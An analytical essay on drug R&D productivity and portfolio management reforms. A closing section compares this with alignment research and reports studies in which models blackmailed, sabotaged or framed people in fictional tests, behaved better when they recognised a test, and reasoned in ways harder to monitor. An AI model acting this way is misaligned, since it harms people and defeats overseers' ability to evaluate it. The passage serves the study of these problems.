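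Some pairs always succeeded. For example, drugs that block the stomach's acid pump never failed against duodenal ulcers. In contrast, companies tried 28 drugs against hardened arteries that block ACAT, an enzyme that helps cells store cholesterol, and all 28 failed. About 23% of all finished projects in the data succeeded, and at that rate the chance of 28 failures in a row is below one in 1,000. Most pairs are much harder to interpret, because 83% of those with only failures had a single project.

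It is circular to call a pair good because a drug succeeded in it. Setting aside one success for each successful pair removes most of the circularity, and 39% of the remaining projects in those pairs succeeded. The mechanism clearly matters, but a good one doesn't guarantee success. Blocking the enzyme NS5B cures hepatitis C, yet only two of 49 finished projects succeeded, largely because of toxicity and viral resistance. Blocking renin lowers blood pressure, but 23 of 24 projects failed, mainly because the body absorbed or handled the drugs badly.

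The 23% overall rate is too high for data that include laboratory projects, because according to CMR's figures only one in twenty molecules entering animal tests reaches the market. Companies rarely announce early failures, so the database must be missing many of them.

Shih and colleagues blame "groupthink" for repeated failures, and wanted companies to question a project more critically when several like it had failed. The possible savings are smaller than the examples suggest. The data contain 193 pairs with at least five failures and no success, which together used up 1,580 projects. If the whole industry had given up on each pair after four failures, it would have avoided 808 projects, less than 5% of all those that finished. (Some were very expensive late trials, so the share of money would be higher.)

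A strict rule against pursuing approaches that had repeatedly failed would also have stopped two drugs that slow Alzheimer's disease. By 2016, companies had abandoned 24 drugs designed to counteract amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's, and none had succeeded. The FDA has since given full approval to two antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, though their benefit is modest.

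### Targets with genetic support

Human genetic evidence is the best-measured predictor of success that a company can check before it starts a project. A gene variant that changes people's risk of a disease is a kind of natural experiment on the protein that the gene encodes. Matthew Nelson and colleagues estimated in 2015 that drugs supported by such evidence were twice as likely to go from clinical trials to approval.

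Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, repeated the analysis with far more genetic data. They matched 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease against 81,939 links between genes and traits. A pair had genetic support if the target's gene had a link to the same disease or a very similar one. They then compared the two groups:

relative success = (share of supported pairs that succeed) / (share of unsupported pairs that succeed)

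This ratio was 2.6 from Phase I to launch. It was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, and above 2 for every other source. It was largely unrelated to how strongly a variant affects the disease. A variant may barely change a protein that a drug can block almost completely.

The advantage is greatest in Phases II and III, when a drug has to work in patients. AI, by contrast, still seems to help mainly in Phase I. According to Roland, AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above the rate at similar companies without AI, but did no better in Phase II. The largest group of these programmes used AI to design a molecule, usually for a known biological target.

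Companies with good geneticists might also have good chemists, which could produce the same ratio even if genetics were useless. Minikel and colleagues largely avoided this problem in one comparison by looking at single drugs that companies had tried in several diseases. The odds of getting further were 82% higher in diseases with genetic support. Better chemistry can't explain the difference, because the molecule was the same in each case.

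Most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug projects had begun, so the evidence itself is less likely to have attracted more money and effort to the supported projects. But it also means few companies had used genetics to choose projects, and it is unclear how much a company would gain by doing so, according to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*.

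The data also cover only mechanisms that reached human trials, so they don't show how many genetic leads are worth pursuing. Type 2 diabetes gives some idea. Of 19 genes that cause inherited forms of diabetes or related syndromes, four encode the targets of approved drugs. Before 2020, large population studies had linked another 217 genes to the disease, but only one of those without evidence from inherited forms encodes such a target. Later studies added 645 genes, two of which encode targets of approved drugs.

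The predicted effect on cost is also modest. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) cites a prediction, based on Nelson's estimate, that raising the share of drugs with genetic support from 15% to 50% would cut the direct cost per launch by 22%, give or take 13 percentage points. That would be a 1.3-fold gain in research efficiency, enough to offset about three years of the decline described by Eroom's law.

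### Ranking projects or starting different ones

A portfolio committee can use genetic evidence only if some of its projects have it. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for just 4.8% of the pairs in active trials. At that rate, a portfolio of 30 projects would have one or two with support. Suppose that 10% of projects succeed on average and that genetic support multiplies the chance by 2.6. Supported projects then succeed 24% of the time and the others 9%. If the company can fund ten of its 30 projects and puts the supported ones first, its success rate rises from 10% to about 11%. If it had started only supported projects, the rate would be 24% even if the committee chose among them at random.

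Companies could start more projects with genetic support. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tried only 1.1% of the possible pairs of protein and disease that have support from human genetics, although drugs can't reach many of the proteins involved. Rivals could still crowd onto the best targets, which is one of Scannell and colleagues' objections to relying on a shared source of evidence. But 4.8% of active projects have genetic support, compared with 4.2% of abandoned ones, so most companies had hardly begun to select for it. If crowding had already cancelled the advantage, the difference should be much larger.

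The delay between a genetic discovery and a drug is a harder problem for managers. Among drug programmes that started from a genetic discovery, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the discovery, and approval an average of 21 years after it. An executive who wants a portfolio with better odds has to change what the laboratories work on long before a committee has any projects to rank.

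## What happened when companies changed how they manage projects

Around 2010, after years of expensive failures late in development, several large drug companies overhauled how they ran research. AstraZeneca published the most detailed account, and its results are the strongest evidence that management can make drug research more productive.

### AstraZeneca's volume targets

In the 2000s AstraZeneca judged its research teams by how many compounds they had in active testing. Its scientists later published a review of the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. They concluded that these volume targets had encouraged teams to promote any candidate that met minimal standards of evidence, according to *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014).

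The review covered 142 projects, and the company had closed about two-thirds of them. The trade site BioPharma Dive gives the success rate in each phase. The last two columns apply those rates to 100 drugs going through trials.

| Phase | AstraZeneca's success rate | Industry's success rate | AstraZeneca drugs left | Industry drugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 59% | 48% | 59 | 48 |
| Phase II | 15% | 29% | 9 | 14 |
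| Phase III | 60% | 67% | 5 | 9 |

AstraZeneca got an unusually large share of its drugs through Phase I and then lost most of them in Phase II, the first real test of whether they worked in patients. An executive who counted only the drugs reaching Phase II would have thought the company was doing well.

A back-up molecule is supposed to replace the lead candidate if it fails, but many of AstraZeneca's were minor variations on the lead, with no reason to expect them to do better. One project had seven back-ups, and all of them failed because of the same toxic effect in animals. Near-copies count as much toward a volume target as independent candidates do, but they add much less to the chance of success. If each candidate has a 4% chance, seven independent ones have a 25% chance of producing at least one success, while seven near-copies have a chance not much above 4%.

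In 40% of the projects that AstraZeneca closed for lack of efficacy, the team had no clear data linking the target to the disease, or no well-validated animal model. Among Phase II projects, 27% of those with human genetic evidence linking the target to the disease had failed, compared with 57% of the rest. Teams may have overstated their earlier doubts about a project once it failed, but they are less likely to misremember whether it had a genetic link.

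### The five criteria

AstraZeneca dropped the volume targets and from 2011 assessed every project against five criteria, which it calls the 5R framework. A project needs the right target (one with a strong link to the disease), the right tissue (the drug reaches it and does what it should there), the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial prospects (AstraZeneca, 2021). Teams had to explain why acting on the target should help, and the early pipeline shrank considerably.

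The success rate from candidate nomination to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) gives an industry benchmark of 6%.

Paul and colleagues' costs per project give a rough estimate of the savings. At AstraZeneca's old success rates, each drug that completed Phase III would have cost about $1.5 billion, including failures but not the cost of capital. At the new rate it would cost roughly $500 million, depending on which phases improved most. This threefold gain is large, but at the average success rates in their model the figure is about $750 million, so the first doubling only brought AstraZeneca up to average. A company that started from average and reached AstraZeneca's new rate would have gained about 1.5-fold.

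The timing also complicates the comparison. A typical drug takes about seven and a half years from the start of animal tests to the end of Phase III, so hardly any candidates that AstraZeneca nominated under the new criteria could have finished Phase III by 2016. The 19% must therefore combine early results for new candidates with late results for older ones. The two periods also leave out 2011, when the overhaul began, so if the company closed a weak project that year, the failure counts in neither period.

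Everyone who reported these results worked for AstraZeneca and owned its shares. When the first review came out, the company was resisting a $117 billion takeover bid from Pfizer, and an improving pipeline was a good argument for staying independent.

BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) also argues that the results don't show whether the framework works for new biology, because they cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. For example, AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug osimertinib went from the first patient to FDA approval in under three years, between 2013 and 2015. It blocks a mutated form of EGFR, a protein that earlier cancer drugs already acted on, and doctors can test patients for the mutation. The five criteria favour this kind of project. Osimertinib was an excellent drug, but EGFR's role in lung cancer was already known.

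AstraZeneca also made more use of "precision medicine" during this period, matching drugs to the patients most likely to respond. The company says the share of its pipeline taking this approach was 10% in 2009 and later reached 90%. This could be counted as a separate cause of the improvement or as part of applying the "right patient" criterion. Either way, the company knew more about its drugs, and a committee could not have gained that knowledge by ranking the old projects more carefully.

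### Did AstraZeneca get more drugs?

A higher success rate does not necessarily mean more drugs. PharmaTimes points out that the number of molecules AstraZeneca was testing fell sharply, while the number entering Phase III stayed the same. Up to that point, the reform had reduced failures without producing more candidates for approval.

AstraZeneca's output probably rose after about 2013, from one new drug every two and a half years to more than one a year. The company launched four new drugs in the decade to about 2013, at $9.6 billion of research spending each, according to a Forbes analysis cited by BioPharma Dive. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts 17 FDA approvals for the company between 2006 and 2022. Even if all four earlier drugs are among those 17, the other 13 came in the last nine years of that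 period. The two sources count differently, however, and some of the later drugs came from other companies.

It is less clear how much of this the five criteria caused, because several of those drugs were in trials before 2011. One was the ovarian cancer drug olaparib, which AstraZeneca halted before Phase III in December 2011, during the overhaul, writing off $285 million. The company revived it in 2013, after a new analysis showed a much larger benefit in women with BRCA mutations. The FDA approved olaparib in 2014, and it later sold more than $2 billion a year.

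By 2022 AstraZeneca's success rate was 23%, against an industry average of 14%, according to *Big Pharma Productivity Frameworks* (2022). Its rate had gone from about three times the industry benchmark to 1.6 times, either because other companies had caught up or because the benchmark had changed. A change in the benchmark is quite likely, since the latest industry-wide estimate of success from Phase I to approval is less than half that average. AstraZeneca announced 16 positive Phase III trials in 2025, which is impressive, but calculating a success rate would also require the number that failed.

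### Lilly's Chorus unit

Eli Lilly made a more radical change a decade earlier, in 2001, when it set up Chorus, a unit that takes a molecule from selection as a candidate to "proof of concept", the first decent evidence in patients that it works and is not obviously dangerous. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) explains how it operated. Chorus had 24 staff and hired about 75 outside firms for most of the laboratory and trial work. It chose experiments by how much they would change the estimated chance of a launch, in either direction. Its staff did not follow drugs into later development, so their next jobs did not depend on good results.

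The article describes two molecules under code names. Lilly had been developing X32 for psychosis since 2001. After three years, brain scans showed that very little of it reached the brain, but the team argued that a tiny amount might be enough and carried on. In 2006 managers handed it to Chorus, which showed within seven months that it had no benefit. Lilly had abandoned the other molecule, 4AB, before any human trial because similar drugs affected vision. Chorus ran several small trials, which found no visual problems and some sign of benefit, and Lilly resumed development.

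By the end of 2007 Chorus had finished with seven molecules and recommended four of them. It worked almost twice as fast as Lilly's standard process, at less than a third of the cost. Owens, Raddad and colleagues (2015), in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D*, report that the unit continued to save substantial time and money over its first decade. These figures again come from the company itself. Some of the savings are postponed costs, because Chorus tests small batches made by a crude process and leaves others to work out how to manufacture the drug properly. That delays the drugs that succeed, but the delay is usually worthwhile because so few of the drugs entering trials reach the market.

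If every company matched Chorus and cut the cost of Phases I and II by two-thirds without changing any success rate, the cost of a new drug in Paul and colleagues' model would fall from $873 million to about $664 million, a 1.3-fold gain in drugs per dollar. This estimate is generous because Chorus only takes drugs as far as proof of concept, which comes before the end of Phase II. Better decisions about which drugs enter Phase III would increase the gain.

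Chorus did not transform Lilly, though. It received about a tenth of the company's spending on early development, and Longman, in *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, describes the main research organisation as sceptical and even anxious about it. Chorus's founders left to do the same kind of work at their own company, Flexion (Citeline, *Flexion*), while Lilly kept the unit. In 2005–2010, when Chorus was well established, only 17% of Lilly's drugs succeeded in Phase III.

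That figure comes from *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, by Roland and Baker of IQVIA's consultancy arm. They credit the recovery to a company-wide reform in the early 2010s, which replaced a volume-driven approach much like AstraZeneca's with fewer projects and stricter standards of evidence. By 2014–2018, Lilly's Phase III success rate was 78%. Such a rapid recovery suggests that the 17% was partly bad luck. The contrast with Chorus is still informative, though, because a good small unit had little effect on the average while nine-tenths of the early budget went through the old system.

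### Pfizer's three tests

When a drug failed in Phase II, Pfizer often couldn't tell whether the target was wrong. *Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (2012) examined Phase II decisions in 44 of the company's programmes and found that most failures were due to lack of efficacy. In 43% of cases, it was impossible to conclude whether the trial had tested the mechanism adequately. A drug that never reaches the tumour, for instance, will fail even if its target matters.

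Pfizer's scientists proposed three checks:

1. Enough of the drug gets to the part of the body where it has to act.
2. Once there, it binds to its target.
3. Binding produces the expected biological effect, such as a fall in the activity of an enzyme.

They found that programmes with a good understanding of all three were more likely to survive Phase II. The checks make a failure informative, but they don't establish that the effect will help patients. If a drug passes all three and patients still don't benefit, the company can drop the target with some confidence. Without the checks, it might try another molecule against a bad target or give up on a good one.

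Pfizer's success rate from first human trial to approval then rose enormously, by its own account. Fernando, Menon and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving end-to-end success in the clinic*, give 2% for 2010 and 21% for 2020, against about 11% for the industry. Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate* reports the phases separately:

| | Through 2015 | Through 2020 |
|---|---|---|
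| Phase I | 48% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 52% |
| Phase III | 70% | 85% |
| All three, multiplied | 5% | 21% |

The improvement came in Phase II, where the three checks should help. Phase III success also rose, so Pfizer had not simply passed weak drugs on to the next stage. But the rate Pfizer reported rose strangely fast, from 9% through 2019 to 21% a year later. If both figures were five-year averages with similar numbers of projects each year, the rate in 2020 would have had to be 60 percentage points higher than in the year it replaced. A change in the calculation or in the mix of projects seems more likely.

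Pfizer's mix of projects changed because the company had stopped neuroscience research, where success rates are low. Suppose that a third of a company's projects are in neuroscience and succeed 5% of the time, while the others succeed 15% of the time. Closing the neuroscience department raises the company's success rate from about 12% to 15% without improving a single project. Roland and Baker list several other changes at Pfizer in those years, including fewer small molecules, stricter rules for trying old drugs in new diseases, and better portfolio governance, so it is impossible to work out the effect of the three checks alone.

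Pfizer's *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed* reports a success rate of 18% at the end of 2022. Rates based on public trial records are lower. Schuhmacher and colleagues divided each company's approvals between 2006 and 2022 by the number of drugs it tested in people, which gives 11.5% for Pfizer, 11.1% for Lilly, 13.2% for AstraZeneca and 13.1% for all 18 companies combined. Those 17 years include time before and after the reforms, so these figures don't contradict the companies' claims, but they show that the three best-known reformers were average or slightly worse over the whole period.

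### Why teams keep weak drugs alive

AstraZeneca's teams were "progression-seeking", meaning they ran projects to advance them, whereas Chorus was designed to be truth-seeking. Lendrem and colleagues argue in *Progression-seeking bias and rational optimism in research and development* (2015) that people who push weak projects forward may be acting rationally. Suppose a drug has a 5% chance of working, its next trial costs $40 million and success would be worth $500 million. Running the trial would lose the company $15 million on average, but it would give the team two more years of interesting work and a small chance of acclaim, while recommending a stop would lead to the team being reorganised.

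In another 2015 paper, Peck and colleagues argue that failing projects are hard to terminate more because of behaviour and incentives than because of missing data. This is a problem for portfolio management because the committee gets most of its information about a project from the team running it.

The best statistical evidence comes from a 2004 study by the economists Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein. They compared small companies that had not yet developed a drug with large, established ones, using 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were worse, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. The gap was wider for small companies with plenty of cash. If worse science were the only cause, cash reserves should not have mattered much. Guedj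 and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to drop it and keep developing it for as long as they can afford to.

A large portfolio makes it easier to stop a project, because a manager with 30 projects can close one and still have a job. But a volume target can cancel that advantage. AstraZeneca had well over 100 projects and showed the same pattern as the small companies, with too many drugs passing Phase I and too few passing Phase II.

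Speed targets can do similar damage. In the 1990s many companies tried to shorten development by doing tasks in parallel, such as preparing for large-scale manufacture while early trials were still running. Lendrem and Lendrem (2014), in *The Development Speed Paradox*, use a simple model to show that this can delay a company's first successful drug when most candidates fail, because work on molecules that later fail uses resources that other candidates need.

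Companies have since become much more willing to stop projects early. Norstella reports that the industry's success rate in Phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40%, and interprets this as companies dropping more drugs at that stage. If they were dropping the right ones, the remaining drugs should succeed more often. But a drug entering Phase II had a 16% chance of approval at the rates Hay and colleagues found for 2003–2011, and a 14% chance at Norstella's rates for 2014–2023. Companies may have taken on harder diseases, which would hide an improvement. Still, the result suggests that stopping more projects early isn't enough. Truth-seeking requires an experiment that can tell a good drug from a bad one, which Phase I trials mostly can't do.

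### Company size and mergers

If portfolio management had large benefits, big companies should be more productive, since they have the most projects to choose from and the most elaborate systems for choosing. In 2013, Ringel and three colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group found that size made no real difference to research productivity. Measures of scientific skill and good judgement, including a willingness to end projects early, did correlate with higher productivity, which fits the AstraZeneca story. This is only a correlation, though, and part of it is automatic, because a company that ends its failures early spends less on them.

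Schuhmacher and colleagues' data allow a second check on size. Grouped by the number of drugs they tested, the 18 companies look like this:

| Companies | Drugs tested in people, 2006–2022 | New drugs approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with 143 to 234 drugs | 1,136 | 144 | 12.7% |
| Seven with 82 to 129 drugs | 710 | 94 | 13.2% |
| Five with 29 to 62 drugs | 246 | 36 | 14.6% |

Chance alone could easily produce these differences. The paper gives Amgen the highest success rate, 22.8%, but its own counts of 13 approvals from 95 drugs give 13.7%. Even the smallest of these companies is large by biotechnology standards, so the table doesn't show how a 30-drug company compares with a one-drug company.

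Managers often justify mergers by the savings in research. In Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2006), Robert Ruffolo, then head of research at Wyeth, cites a study that found research productivity almost 50% lower three years after a merger. In the same article, a Pfizer executive recalls that mergers left the company with over 1,000 standard procedures, which it worked hard to reduce to fewer than 50. Mergers also lead companies to close laboratories. *Create a translational medicine knowledge repository* names four large Pfizer sites that closed or lost their drug discovery work, and notes that these sites had discovered or developed many successful drugs as well as many failures.

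Simple before-and-after comparisons can make mergers look worse than they are, however, because companies often merge when their pipelines are already poor. Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2007) therefore compared merged companies with others that had been equally likely to merge, and found little difference in later performance among large companies. Carmine Ornaghi (2009) also used a comparison group and found that the merged companies did worse at research. There is no good evidence that mergers help, but running totals of approvals at individual companies kept rising at the same rate through the big mergers, which suggests that any harm is either temporary or too small to distinguish from noise.

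An acquisition can also reduce the number of drugs because the buyer manages its portfolio well. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), found that companies were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it would compete with one they already sold. They estimated that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were made to eliminate a future competitor. Closing such a project is the correct decision by risk-adjusted net present value, because much of the new drug's sales would replace sales of the old one.

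### Pfizer's early GLP-1 project

Success rates reflect the bad drugs that a company pursues but not the good ones that it drops. The most expensive known case of dropping a good drug may be GLP-1, the gut hormone behind the obesity drugs that have revived the industry's forecast returns.

In a 2024 essay, Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, described founding a small company, MetaBio, with several colleagues in the late 1980s. MetaBio worked on GLP-1 as a treatment for type 2 diabetes with money from Pfizer. Early studies in people were encouraging, but Pfizer withdrew around 1990 because it did not believe there would be a market for another injected diabetes treatment besides insulin. The first drug of this class, Amylin and Lilly's twice-daily injection exenatide, reached American patients in 2005. Pfizer later tried to develop its own GLP-1 pills. It dropped the last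 of its main candidates in 2025 and bought the obesity company Metsera the same year for up to $10 billion.

Pfizer's decision to close its GLP-1 project was more defensible than it looks. Natural GLP-1 breaks down in the blood within minutes, and chemists needed many years to make versions that last for a day and then a week. Pfizer's patents might well have expired before the obesity market existed. At a discount rate of 10%, a billion dollars of profit in 2021 was worth about $52 million in 1990, before allowing for the risk of failure. The case is also famous because GLP-1 drugs eventually succeeded, and few people write about the hundreds of projects that Pfizer was right to close.

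According to Flier, the biology was promising and Pfizer stopped work on GLP-1 because of a sales forecast. The forecast was a decision tool, and probably had low predictive validity over 15 or 30 years. AstraZeneca's five criteria also include "right commercial potential", so a strict committee that applied all five to GLP-1 in 1990 could easily have reached the same conclusion.

PharmaTimes also criticizes strict criteria in general, because a company that demands a clear hypothesis for every project may have fewer lucky discoveries as well as fewer failures. It cites a 2012 estimate that serendipity played some part in the discovery of 24% of the drugs then on the market, and 35% of cancer drugs. The criticism is plausible, but most lucky discoveries happen while people are testing a drug for some other good reason, which the five criteria allow.

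### One company's gain and the industry's

AstraZeneca's reform was probably good for AstraZeneca. But Eroom's law is about how many drugs the whole industry gets for its research spending, and a company can raise its own success rate without adding any drugs to the industry's total.

The simplest way for a company to improve its record is to leave the difficult work to others. When Pfizer gave up neuroscience in 2018, it put several of its drugs into a new company, Cerevel. One of them, tavapadon, succeeded in late trials for Parkinson's disease in 2024. Another, emraclidine, failed in Phase II trials for schizophrenia the same year. Both results count in the industry's record but not in Pfizer's. Companies can also buy drugs that have already passed the riskiest stages. Schuhmacher and colleagues report that the leading companies got 65% of their new drugs from outside between 2015 and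 2021.

Roland and Baker see an improvement across large companies as a group. In their model, the median cost per approval at 14 of them fell from $4.0 billion in 2012–2016 to $3.1 billion in 2017–2021. But actual spending per new drug at the largest companies rose between roughly the same two periods. The two figures can differ because Roland and Baker calculate what an approval should cost from each company's success rates and timelines and an estimated cost for each phase, rather than dividing total spending by the number of drugs approved. The modelled cost can therefore fall while the real cost rises if success rates improve but companies spend more on each project or on things the model leaves out.

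Their model is useful for showing how the timing of failures affects cost. In it, two hypothetical companies each get 10% of their drugs through all three phases, but the first loses most of its drugs in Phases I and II, while the second loses more in Phase III. The first company spends $2.9 billion per approval, about 17% less than the $3.5 billion the second spends.

### Better rankings or better evidence

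The reforms with the best results improved the evidence companies used to judge their projects. AstraZeneca stopped rewarding volume and demanded stronger evidence about its targets. Chorus paid for decisive experiments and employed people with no stake in the results. Pfizer checked that its trials tested what they were meant to test. Scannell and Singh describe AstraZeneca's framework as a way to reduce the errors and biases that keep a company's decision criteria from matching what happens in patients. By contrast, SmithKline Beecham's celebrated reform improved how the company valued and ranked its existing projects, and the only reported gain is a forecast.

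The Harvard Business Review article describes a case from outside the drug industry, in which a global chemicals company tried both kinds of reform in turn. It first introduced staged decisions, rigorous reviews and strict timelines. Skilful project champions found whatever numbers they needed to pass the reviews, and the failure rate did not improve. The company then recruited people with a truth-seeking temperament for the early stage, and productivity went up. The article doesn't name the company or give any figures, so this is an anecdote, but it is what we would expect from the mathematics of committees.

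Portfolio management still matters alongside the science. Managers decided to abolish the volume targets, a committee has to enforce the five criteria, and somebody has to decide to pay for a decisive experiment when the team would prefer to avoid it. These are good management decisions, but they are different from the ones that the valuation methods of the 1990s were meant to improve.

### The missing comparison

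Research efficiency fell while companies were adopting portfolio management, but this doesn't prove that the methods failed, because they may have slowed the decline. Testing this would require a second drug industry with the same science, regulators and diseases that never adopted them. Small biotechnology companies are the closest comparison, but a poor one, because they choose different projects and sell many of the good ones to large companies.

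The smoothness of the decline puts a rough limit on how much the methods could have helped. At one halving every nine years, efficiency fell about 4.7-fold between 1990 and 2010. Suppose that portfolio management had raised efficiency 1.3-fold over those 20 years. Without it, the fall would have been 6.1-fold, or a halving every 7.7 years. The other causes of the decline would then have had to speed up slightly at just the time that the methods spread, which is a small coincidence and easy to believe. If the methods had raised efficiency threefold, the fall without them would have been 14-fold, a halving every five years or so. The other causes would have had to become far stronger, by almost exactly the right amount to keep the line straight. That is possible, but there is no independent sign of it. (Some of the benefit could also have arrived after 2010, since early projects take so long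 to reach the market.)

Portfolio management may well have been worth what companies paid for it. A 1.3-fold gain on a budget of tens of billions of dollars a year is worth a lot of money, even if it is barely visible in the long-run data. It can fairly be called a failure only in relation to the larger hope that better management would stop or reverse the decline in productivity.

A large company could run a proper experiment by randomly assigning molecules to two ways of managing them. Lilly could have done this because it ran Chorus alongside its standard process, but nobody seems to have reported a random assignment. Differences in cost and speed would show up quickly, but differences in the quality of decisions would take longer. A company would need about 160 molecules in each group to distinguish a 45% success rate in Phase II from a 30% rate with reasonable confidence, but Chorus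 took on 19 in its first six years.

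## How far the drug industry's experience applies to AI alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Its teams have more ideas than people to pursue them, and they judge those ideas by tests that stand in for the outcome they want. They put models in invented situations and hope that the results hold in real ones, including for models not yet built, much as drug companies test compounds in mice and hope that the results hold in patients. Applying the drug industry's experience to alignment is an inference by analogy, and parts of the analogy fit badly.

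### How laboratories choose what to work on

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) is an early public statement of how an AI laboratory chooses its research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not know how hard alignment would be, so it wanted projects that covered a wide range of scenarios, from easy to very hard. Drug companies' strategic buckets serve a similar purpose. Anthropic named the lines of research it was most hopeful about, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but it did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. In 2025, its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* still described "a portfolio of approaches", with interpretability among the riskiest and potentially most rewarding.

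Later statements favour work that produces results sooner. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind advised researchers, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, to choose the most important problems according to their comparative advantage. They also recommended checking progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems that should track the larger goal. *Reverse engineering*, part of Shallow Review's 2025 survey of the field, estimated that 100 to 200 people worked full time on the older, more ambitious aim of working out a model's internal mechanisms. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 people worked on the group of projects that includes the DeepMind essay.

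Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why Claude and other systems have done things their developers did not want, including attacking real computer systems.

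According to OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. AI agents do a growing share of the other work, but high-level planning is a tiny fraction of their output.

The drug industry's standard valuation method, risk-adjusted net present value, would be hard to apply to any of these choices. It requires a future cash flow and a probability of success, and an alignment team has test scores but no good estimate of either.

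### Do the tests predict behaviour elsewhere?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran an unusually clear experiment on this at Anthropic. Their test put a model in fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait 22% of the time. The researchers then trained versions of the model on different data and repeated the test:

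| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| The same kind of examples, nearly three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma, 1/28 as much data as the row above | 1% |

The last two methods tied on this test, but the model trained on giving advice behaved best overall on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test raised the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A committee that ranked projects by test score would have had no reason to prefer the better method, except that it needed less data.

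Anthropic had already used the weaker method on a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It trained the model on invented dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations very different from those in its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, though it supports the same conclusion.

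Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on an alignment test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Drug researchers have a milder version of this problem. Repeated experiments on mice with strokes don't change how well those mice predict results in human patients, but an alignment test becomes a worse guide once researchers train models on cases like it.

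Publishing an alignment test can also make it less useful. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenarios, so that neither could have learned about them in pretraining. Later models may have been trained on text that describes the scenarios. Scannell and Bosley suggested that good disease models fall out of use because they lead to cures, but good alignment tests may fall out of use because they end up in training data.

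The problem of narrow training has persisted. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model's earlier training matters as well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after showing them different documents about how they were supposed to behave. The models generalised to different values. A test that covered only the behaviour in the shared training could easily miss this difference.

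### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Lindsey's team examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by finding a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to suspected testing, then subtracting it while the model ran. The model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the DeepMind essay.

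Subtracting an internal pattern may disturb the model in other ways, so the 8% isn't a clean measure of how the model behaves in real use. But it is good reason to distrust the 0%. Anthropic had trained this model on dilemmas resembling its tests, which may partly explain why it recognised the tests.

An AI model may behave better when it suspects that it is being tested. Drug trials have a roughly similar problem, because patients who know that they are taking the real drug may report feeling better. A good trial keeps patients from finding out, and suppressing a model's suspicion of a test is a similar form of blinding. This problem does not arise with mice, which do not know that they are being used to test a drug.

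The other common way to catch a model that behaves well only when tested is to read its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A check can therefore lose predictive validity from one model to the next even if the check stays the same.

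### What more experiments buy

AI agents have greatly increased how much research a laboratory can attempt. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures that OpenAI published in November for tasks that researchers delegated to agents:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
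| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. Success rates varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and about 25% for complex code that runs finished models. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement.

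The slowest step in a project limits the gain from faster experiments. Suppose that designing tests and checking results takes a third of the time in an alignment project, and agents make everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 40% as long, a 2.5-fold gain. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

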